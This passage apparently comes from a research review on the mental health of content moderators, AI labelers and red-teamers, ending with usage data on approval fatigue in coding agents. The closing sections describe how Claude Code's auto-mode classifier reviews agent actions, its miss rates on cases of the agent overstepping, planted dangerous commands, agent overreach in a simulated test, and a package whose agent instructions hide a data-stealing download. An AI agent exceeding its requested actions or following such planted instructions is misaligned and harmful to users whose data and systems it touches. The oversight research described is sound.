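Gauthier and colleagues then recruited 19 moderators and 26 other workers in the Seattle area. The other workers labelled data or provided technical support, and didn't expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Trained interviewers assessed everyone for psychiatric disorders twice, three months apart, and licensed psychologists reviewed their judgements.

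| First assessment | Moderators (19) | Labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: probable PTSD | 5 (26%) | 4 (15%) |
| Questionnaire: probable depression | 8 (42%) | 8 (31%) |
| Questionnaire: moderate or severe bodily complaints | 17 (89%) | 13 (50%) |
| Questionnaire: hazardous drinking | 2 (11%) | 10 (38%) |
| Interview: current PTSD | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Interview: current mood disorder | 3 (16%) | 0 |
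| Interview: major depression in the past | 11 (58%) | 7 (27%) |

The questionnaire indicated probable PTSD in five of the 19 moderators, but interviewers diagnosed only one. If the questionnaire overcounted to the same extent in the four-country survey, the rate there would be closer to 5 percent than 26, but 19 people are too few to support that correction. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 25 percent.

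The most striking number in the study is the difference in how severe the interviewers judged people's PTSD symptoms to be, d = 1.50. *Cohen's d* expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

Moderators' symptoms averaged 5.61 on a scale that runs to 80, and the other group's averaged 0.04. Both averages are far below the level of illness, although the d of 1.50 is well above the 0.8 that researchers usually call a large effect. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one because of their work, compared with one of the 26 people in the other group. That person scored 1, and the other 25 counted as 0. Because almost everyone in that group scored 0, its scores hardly varied, which makes d larger. The d of 1.50 therefore mainly reflects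 that moderators had traumatic work to be asked about and mild symptoms connected with it.

The difference in mood disorders also needs careful interpretation. Gauthier and colleagues report a *relative risk* (one group's rate divided by the other's) of 8.22. No one in the comparison group had a current mood disorder, so the researchers needed a statistical adjustment to calculate this ratio. A single case in that group would have reduced it to about four.

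After three months, the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD severity remained (d = 1.21). Moderators also reported more unwanted memories of work, about 11 in two weeks compared with 4 in the other group, a difference that had not been significant at the first assessment. The groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders, and the difference in bodily complaints was no longer significant.

The comparison group is useful to AI developers because it included ordinary data labelers as well as customer support staff. In interviews, this group had fewer mood disorders and PTSD symptoms than the moderators, which suggests that the risk comes from the harmful material, or from how companies organise work with it, rather than from labeling itself. Comparing two recipes four hundred times is a burden, but this study gives no reason to expect trauma from it. On the questionnaires, however, the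 two groups did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression, and the comparison workers had more drinking problems. Gauthier and colleagues point out that customer support jobs are often stressful too, which would make moderators look healthier by comparison.

### Amount of exposure and conditions at work

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the workplace and how people cope, not only on the "dose" of exposure. Hours per day with distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression in either of their samples once they controlled for other features of the work. Worse ratings of workplace culture were associated with more depression in both samples.

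Two British-led surveys did link more frequent exposure to worse mental health. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found that moderators who saw distressing content every day had more psychological distress and *secondary trauma* than those who saw it less than once a month. Secondary trauma means PTSD-like symptoms and a darker view of the world that come from other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Compared with exposure less than once a month, daily exposure was associated with scores 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale and 8.9 points higher on a secondary-trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85.

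Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but people who encountered such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who rarely or never did, with averages only about 0.2 points apart on either scale. The pattern looks more like a jump between less-than-daily and daily exposure than a steady rise.

The disagreement with Gauthier and colleagues is smaller than it seems, partly because the researchers counted different things. Gauthier and colleagues counted hours spent on *potentially* distressing material, while Spence and DeMarco counted how often people encountered distressing material. A moderator can spend four hours on flagged posts that turn out to be harmless, or see a murder in the first five minutes. The second measure is probably closer to what harms people, but it is more subjective. Someone who is already anxious may find more of the same posts distressing,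 so some of the association could exist because poor health increases reported exposure.

Hours of exposure also varied too little to test their effect well. Most moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' samples spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because employers limited it. Among the international moderators who had experienced a trauma, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire (95 percent confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). Four extra hours a day could go with anything from about 2.6 fewer points to 7.6 more, which is too imprecise to show that longer exposure is harmless.

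Gauthier and colleagues' analysis of working conditions held constant how much people's unwanted memories of work upset them, which is a symptom of PTSD. If long hours cause upsetting memories, an analysis that compares only people with equally upsetting memories removes much of the effect it is meant to measure.

The same problem affects the first survey by Spence and colleagues. The link between exposure and symptoms was no longer significant once they controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and feeling bad about taking breaks. They concluded that good working conditions protect people from the material. They may be right, but constant exposure might also make people feel worse about taking breaks and withdraw from their colleagues. In that case, some of the apparent effect of the workplace would be an effect of the material.

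The evidence that the workplace affects symptoms also has weaknesses. The same people reported their symptoms and rated their employers, and depression can make any employer look worse. In the Seattle sample, working conditions at the first assessment did not predict symptoms three months later. Negative thoughts did predict them and were the strongest predictor overall, but the questionnaire used to measure these thoughts includes statements such as "I'm a loser", which are close to symptoms of depression. The result may therefore show little more than that people who were already depressed tended to remain so.

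Both exposure and working conditions probably matter, but these surveys don't show how much each contributes. Nor do they show that good management makes unlimited exposure to graphic material safe. When AI systems choose their own queries, how often upsetting items appear deserves at least as much attention as how many hours people spend reviewing material. OpenAI's filter selected texts that probably broke the rules, which greatly reduced how much labelers had to read. But it also filled more of each hour with the texts most likely to disturb them, and a limit on hours alone wouldn't prevent that.

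### Who answers, who leaves and what they were like before

Spence and colleagues found participants through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many moderators saw it and ignored it. About 35 percent of those who answered had moderate or severe distress, but people whom the work had hurt may have been more likely to take part. Spence and DeMarco therefore surveyed the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 80 percent answered, and 24 percent of those who answered had moderate or severe distress.

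The second figure may be lower because self-selection had inflated the first, or because the company's staff were younger, more often male and newer to the job than the earlier participants. Surprisingly, half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that this may be because the company had designed a wellbeing service especially for moderators.

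Surveys of current staff can also miss harm, because the worst affected people may already have quit. Without measurements from before people started the job, researchers can't tell whether it made them ill. In Seattle, 58 percent of the moderators had been through major depression at some point, but some of those episodes may have happened years before the job.

Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, come closest to providing a baseline. They work for TaskUs, which employs moderators, and followed 311 of its staff from their first three months in the job. All had access to resilience training. Average secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. On a scale from 10 to 50, it was 21.1 at the start, 21.5 some months later and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout increased slightly, and satisfaction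 from helping others fell slightly.

This is useful evidence against the view that every moderator soon becomes traumatised. But the first measurement came after two months of work on average, so it would miss an early shock. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, and the study had no control group. Only 131 people had results for the last stage. The published averages imply that they began with a stress score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the 180 who were missing. Some of the missing had left, some chose not to answer and others had started too late, but the data don't show who was in which group. Among the 131, stress rose to 21.2, which was also not a significant change. An average can stay level while a few people get much worse, and those few may be the people a developer should worry about.

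### Labelers and red-teamers

Few researchers have surveyed people who judge harmful material for AI. Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Microsoft Research did in mid-2023 for *AURA* (unrelated to the automated survey system of the same name). They surveyed 67 people, recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and interviewed 22. Thirty-six of the 67 labeled data and nine were red-teamers, but the jobs overlapped. Only 11 people did labeling alone, and four did red-teaming alone.

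On average, these workers rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and they rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Those who spent longer each day on the material without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in unbroken hours would account for about 18 percent of the variation in sleep. These results are milder than those of the four-country survey, but Zhang and colleagues used a few general questions rather than clinical scales. Long hours may also disturb sleep in any kind of work.

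Red-teamers spent less time on harmful content than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Their work also differs in that they have to produce the harmful content as well as judge it, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that they do so repeatedly.

Writing harmful prompts can cause *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own values. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt worse about themselves as they got better at making a model misbehave. One preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because someone else had thought of them. Asking a person to write something cruel is therefore different from asking whether a given text is cruel, even if both produce the same training example.

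### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the effects of a single red-teaming session on 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom employers and others often treat as less able. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to make chatbots disparage people like themselves and rated how harmful the replies were. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

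The 20 participants' distress rose sharply (d = 1.08, here the average change divided by the spread of the changes). They became more conscious of stigma, and their esteem for their group, especially their sense of how others regard it, fell moderately (d = 0.47). Their self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. The researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant, knowing that the chatbot had learned from what society writes, said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

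The same people also took pride in the work. They welcomed a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination, and many felt they were protecting others. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes for the work. Some were comforted when a chatbot refused to insult them, although one person whose attacks on the chatbot all failed was ashamed of having repeatedly argued for their own inferiority.

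Participants knew things that outsiders don't, such as how parents in competitive neighbourhoods talk about tutors from the wrong university. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. Excluding such people to spare their feelings would take away work that many of them value, and would probably leave more of the bias in the model.

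The study can't show how long the harm or the pride lasts, because the researchers took their measurements straight after the task. They also had no comparison group. No participants reported lasting distress to the researchers, but the researchers had turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, warned everyone in advance and let people stop at any time with full pay. An ordinary workforce without those precautions might fare worse.

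### Does it hurt to ask about trauma or suicide?

Research on direct questions about people's own trauma indicates that an AI system need not avoid every painful subject. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined results from 73,959 adults who had taken part in trauma research. The questions caused some immediate but not extreme distress. People with a history of trauma or with PTSD felt more distress, particularly in interviews. Even so, participants generally found the experience positive and didn't regret it.

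*Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about a quarter of participants reported upset, unwanted thoughts or other distress. The estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 4 to 50 percent.

How distressing a question is depends partly on its form. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking therapy after violence or abuse. Eight percent found the questionnaires distressing, 19 percent the clinical interview and 53 percent talking about the trauma. Yet 95 percent would have been willing to go through a similar assessment again, so finding a question distressing doesn't always mean that a person would rather not have been asked.

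Warnings may help too. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, students in Northern Ireland answered explicit questions about sexual trauma. Those who had experienced it reported as much benefit as those who hadn't, and neither group found the questions too personal. The researchers had told everyone what to expect and suspect that this reduced distress, but the warning may also have kept away people who dreaded the questions.

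Many people fear that asking about suicide could plant the idea. According to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65 percent of the research-ethics committee members in one survey were concerned that suicide research might increase the risk. DeCou and Schumann, in *On the iatrogenic risk of assessing suicidality*, pooled 13 studies designed to detect such harm and found no significant effect.

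*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises the strongest single test, a randomised trial in schools. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards than students who didn't. Among students already at high risk, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those who didn't.

Repeating the questions doesn't seem to be dangerous either. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, researchers repeatedly asked patients about suicidal thoughts over four weeks. On average, the thoughts became very slightly less severe in the first two weeks and showed no clear trend in the last two, but a small number of patients did react badly.

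### Why judging graphic material is different

These results don't show that labeling graphic material is safe, because a survivor who answers a question about an assault already has the memory, while a labeler who watches a video of one forms a new memory. Jaffe, speaking about the meta-analysis in University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), distinguished talking about trauma from experiencing it. Under DSM-5, repeated viewing at work falls under experiencing trauma, since it can count as the traumatic event.

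Participants in well-run research can also stop whenever they like. Jaffe's colleague David DiLillo gave this as one reason the questions do so little harm. Labelers with a quota, however, may lose pay or their job if they skip an item. The questions may also help survivors, because therapy for PTSD often involves describing what happened. Nobody has suggested that labelers benefit in this way from reading hundreds of descriptions of other people's assaults.

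People who hear about other people's trauma for a living are a better comparison for labelers than research participants are. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of 15 studies in which 45 percent of those who worked with refugees and other displaced people had secondary traumatic stress. Some relived the stories they had heard. Unlike most labelers, these workers could at least help the people whose stories they heard.

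Consent and control don't remove the risk. Kim and colleagues' participants had both, and a quarter still reacted in worrying ways after 45 minutes. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effects of graphic content, repetition and compulsion, so it isn't clear how much safer labeling would be if people could skip items but still saw hundreds a day.

A personal question from an assistant usually resembles the questions asked in the trauma research. If an assistant helping a user write a eulogy for their father asks how he died, the user already knows the answer and can decline to discuss it. It would be better for the assistant to say why it is asking, since the user, unlike a research volunteer, has had no warning. When a user hints at suicide, the assistant has little reason to avoid asking about it directly for fear of making things worse. However, these studies did not test what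 happens when a chatbot asks the question, the user says yes, and the chatbot has no one to call on.

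## Worker testimony and investigative reporting

Researchers who count symptoms seldom describe the questions workers had to answer. Journalists, unions and workers have supplied much of that detail, including how long the texts were, how fast workers had to read them and what they lost if they stopped. The best-documented case is that of workers in Kenya who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of them and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, for the TIME magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

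### The Kenya case

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs labelers in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted labeled examples to train a toxic-content detector, which it later built into ChatGPT. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail.

About three dozen people worked in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of the workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a labeler has an average of just over two minutes per passage, which is too short to read a thousand words, since that takes about four minutes. At 70 a shift, the average is nearly eight minutes, which leaves time to read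 a passage of that length and think about it.

Some passages were also hard to classify. One labeler, judging an explicit story that began with a rape and later portrayed the victim as willing, asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. Vague categories add to labelers' distress as well as their burden, because a labeler who can't decide has to reread the scene.

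Junior labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. By Perrigo's calculation, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and senior staff who checked the labels could make $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The bonus for explicit material added about 40 percent to a junior labeler's basic salary, so moving to milder texts would have meant a large pay cut.

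All four workers said the work had mentally scarred them. They could see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. If that account is accurate, Sama set the pace at which workers read the material OpenAI chose, and OpenAI's understanding of the safeguards differed greatly from what the four workers described.

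Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after starting to collect sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project. It delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said that it never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it did not open the files. Employees said managers gave them another reason for the cancellation, a TIME report that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

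Withdrawing the questions spared the labelers from reading the texts, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled managers explaining that Sama no longer wanted to expose staff to such content. The workers answered that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

### Later accounts, and how far to trust them

Several groups have since collected testimony on a larger scale. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the human rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 labelers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem alleges psychological harm, excessive targets and punishment for speaking out. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*, OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence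 for them. Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found participants through social media and worker networks, so the survey's percentages describe the respondents, not American labelers in general.

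Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, interviewed 32 current or recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda and gave the company 3 points out of 10 for working conditions. Sama took part but did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. The company had stopped doing content moderation in March 2023, so the interviews show what is still hard about the work without most of the graphic material. An image annotator said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container".

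Testimony like this is good evidence that a practice existed. In the Kenya case, contracts and payslips support the workers' accounts, and OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had contributed to its tool. The dispute over counselling is harder to settle because four people's memories conflict with a company's statement.

Testimony can also show what caused harm. One of the Kenyan labelers had recurring visions of a sexual scene he had read. The content of the visions points to the text that caused them, which a depression score can't do, though a clinician would still have to determine whether he had a disorder. But when a worker reports insomnia after months of low pay, long hours and graphic images, an interview can't separate the causes.

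Testimony also cannot show how common a harm is. Four of the roughly 36 workers on the Kenyan project said it had scarred them, which puts the minimum rate at about one in nine. The others may have been fine, or they may have been too afraid of losing their jobs to talk to a reporter.

Figures from a single worker also need checking. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), an article by an Equidem investigator, quotes a moderator in Colombia who had to handle 700 to 1,000 cases per normal shift, averaging 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds would take only three hours and twenty minutes. Breaks, waiting or other duties might fill the rest of the shift, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The quote is better evidence of how relentless the quota felt than of the exact pace.

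### Too little warning, and refusals that cost money

Two Kenyan workers have described taking a job without knowing what it involved. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports that James Oyange, a moderator, thought he was joining a call centre and learned the truth after he started. *Report Reveals the Devastating Cost of AI Intimacy* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025) describes how Michael Geoffrey Asia, a labeler, moved into chat work without knowing that he would have to assume false identities.

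Warnings seem to be more common in the United States, where 70 percent of the workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. But workers who sign at the start of a project still don't know which items will be upsetting, and they may not be signing voluntarily. Eleven percent said they would be fired if they refused. A contractor on Google projects said that her employer called the form mandatory and that she had to ask a team leader before leaving a distressing task.

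Most of the American respondents could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but the consequences were often a problem. A worker at the contractor Telus, who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured, expected that opting out might leave them with no tasks. Like the Kenyan bonus, this risk makes a formal right to refuse hard to use.

People may also want to skip a question because they can't answer it. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialist answers they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. That removes one way of saying "I don't know", which makes non-attitudes (answers that don't reflect a real opinion) more likely.

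### Quotas and timers

Time pressure is the most widely supported complaint. Workers at different companies in Kenya, Colombia and the United States describe it independently, and the companies mostly dispute the numbers rather than the existence of targets. In the American survey, 69 percent of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours, and not being paid for any extra time. Such a limit harms the data as well as the worker, because the worker has to judge long videos without watching all of them.

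Quotas also undermine the help that employers offer. Perrigo's interviewees in 2022 said productivity demands kept them from counselling. Three years later, workers told Fairwork that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama has since changed its policy to count these sessions as working time. The two accounts come from different projects and interviewers, so the conflict between targets and support was probably real.

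A uniform target does not account for differences in difficulty between questions. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports testimony that moderators could lose money for missing their metrics even when the content was complex and unclear. Sama now calculates daily targets automatically from a team's average performance, which should at least keep the targets achievable for ordinary workers. But active learning selects difficult items, so a target based on last month's easier items would be too high.

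### Looking closely, writing and playing a part

A moderator can remove a video as soon as they recognise a murder, but some labeling tasks require a much longer look. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP about annotating crime-scene photographs for a system that would write autopsy reports. Labelers had to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" and outline them, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the labeler Asia spent eight hours a day annotating every frame of pornographic videos. More precise answers require workers to look more closely, so clinical studies of moderators may underestimate the distress these tasks cause.

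Other tasks require people to produce the harmful material. Workers suing Scale AI, a large labeling company, say they had to converse with a chatbot about how to commit suicide, poison someone or commit murder. A former worker on Outlier, a Scale platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a red-teaming task called *adversarial probing*. The worker had two hours, had to continue until the model broke, and earned nothing if it didn't.

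That payment rule pressures workers to write whatever works, however cruel. It also discards useful information, because two hours of failed attacks are evidence that the model is robust. Scale told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and that they can stop a task at any time. The worker's account is compatible with this, because someone who is free to stop can still lose two hours' pay.

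In his second job, which he did after his shift, Asia chatted with people who were seeking romance or sex from what they took to be an AI companion, and switched between male and female personas as an algorithm instructed. He supplied the conversation rather than answering queries about it, but a red-teamer who has to stay in character does similar work. Koebler reports that Asia developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties that strained his marriage. Asia did both jobs in the same period, so we can't tell from his account which did more harm.

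*The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) is a worker's own account, published through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces and choose how to present the results. This method brings out things an outside interviewer might not think to ask about. It also gives the worker's interpretation a larger role, and Asia now campaigns for better conditions as secretary general of the Data Labelers Association.

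### Secrecy and purpose

*Non-disclosure agreements*, contracts that forbid people to discuss their work, appear in testimony from several countries. Equidem says they silence workers, and an American contractor complained of being unable to describe the job on a résumé. The Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in late 2025, is campaigning against the strictest of these agreements. Sama's workers told Fairwork that they kept quiet about problems because they feared their employer might not renew their short contracts.

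Secrecy may deepen distress by cutting people off from friends and family who could help. The survey by Spence and colleagues linked supportive coworkers to fewer symptoms, which makes this plausible, but nobody in these reports tested it. Secrecy also hurts the developer, because people who are afraid to complain will not report that a question is unclear or upsetting.

There is less evidence about the effects of not knowing a task's purpose, and it comes mostly from people who did know and found that it helped. One American rater, who used to support victims of crime, volunteered for sensitive tasks because "someone has to train the bot". The South Korean students who attacked stereotypes about themselves took similar pride in protecting others. Telling labelers why a question matters might therefore make hard material easier to bear, but it could also steer their answers, as happened in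 the experiments on wording.

### Lawsuits

Labelers have sued, claiming psychological harm, but no court appears to have decided whether labeling for AI made anyone ill. In Schuster v. Scale AI, in federal court in northern California, independent contractors allege depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury on behalf of a class of workers. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, described the case as pending in 2025. In October 2025, AFP reported that cases against Scale were continuing and that the company declined to comment.

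Scale has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a different dispute, over wages and whether it wrongly classed workers as contractors, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Outlier workers brought the claims about disturbing prompts in a separate suit. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a privacy group filed the newest complaints in four European countries in October 2026. These concern surveillance of Outlier workers rather than distress, and Scale rejects them.

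Content moderators' lawsuits have not produced a clear answer either. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that TikTok settled with Reece Young, who said he had watched hours of disturbing videos for the company. The court order did not specify the terms. His co-plaintiff, Ashley Velez, had signed a contract with Telus that required disputes to go to arbitration, and Courthouse News reports that the same judge enforced it. In Kenya, more than 140 former Facebook moderators have sued Meta and Sama over PTSD, anxiety and depression, and IHRB still described their claims as allegations in June 2025. A trial could test medical evidence about what caused a particular person's illness, which interviews can't do, but a settlement or private arbitration usually ends the case before the public learns the answer.

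## Usage data: permission requests and questions that prolong a conversation

Researchers can use records from coding agents to measure how far attention falls as questions accumulate, which they can't do with labelers' accounts of quotas. A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and it may ask for approval dozens of times a day. The software logs every request and answer, and researchers can insert a request that nobody should approve to see whether users approve it.

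### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before every change to a file and every *shell command*, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The company attributed the high rate to *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention from answering too many requests. That August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same users and kinds of request, so the rise may not mean that people became less careful.

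Even a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which would do harm. A user who reads every request and makes no mistakes approves 995 of them, or 99.5 percent, while a user who clicks "yes" without looking approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point, but only the first user stops the harmful actions. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

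Many users switch the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. But some of these users may be supervising in another way. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, published by The Decoder, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may well be a better overseer than someone who clicks through every prompt.

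Independent surveys support the idea of fatigue, though they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of the 16 users it surveyed clicked "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

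Developers who review an agent's code closely aren't necessarily careful when they approve its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. Warnings about what can go wrong therefore look like a weak remedy for approval fatigue.

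### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Researchers can measure attention directly only by planting a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

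The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. Those figures imply that the classifier missed 116 commands, of which people caught six, or about 5 percent. Having a tired person check the commands the classifier allowed would have added almost nothing in this test.

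If testers refused only 17 percent of dangerous commands near the start, fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes", some may not have understood the command, and some may not have cared what happened to a practice computer. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more closely. Fatigue may not explain the drop to 5 percent either. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the beginning.

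Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it published the test to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. The change also helps it sell the product, and *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic ran the comparison on commands it chose itself, which the page describes only as clearly dangerous.

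Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. Willison also notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. One example is a software package whose instructions for the agent include downloading some files before running a test. The download command would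 look like an ordinary part of the job even if the download stole data.

No independent group has repeated the test with 1,053 people, but a smaller experiment shows that 13.6 percent is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked an average of 59.6 percent of those seven. They had good reason to keep checking, because the session was short, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the user's request. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what a developer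 faces.

### Automatic review in place of a question

Anthropic's replacement, *auto mode*, sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. Reading files and editing the project's own files go ahead without review. For other actions, a fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve an action it should block. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

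In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

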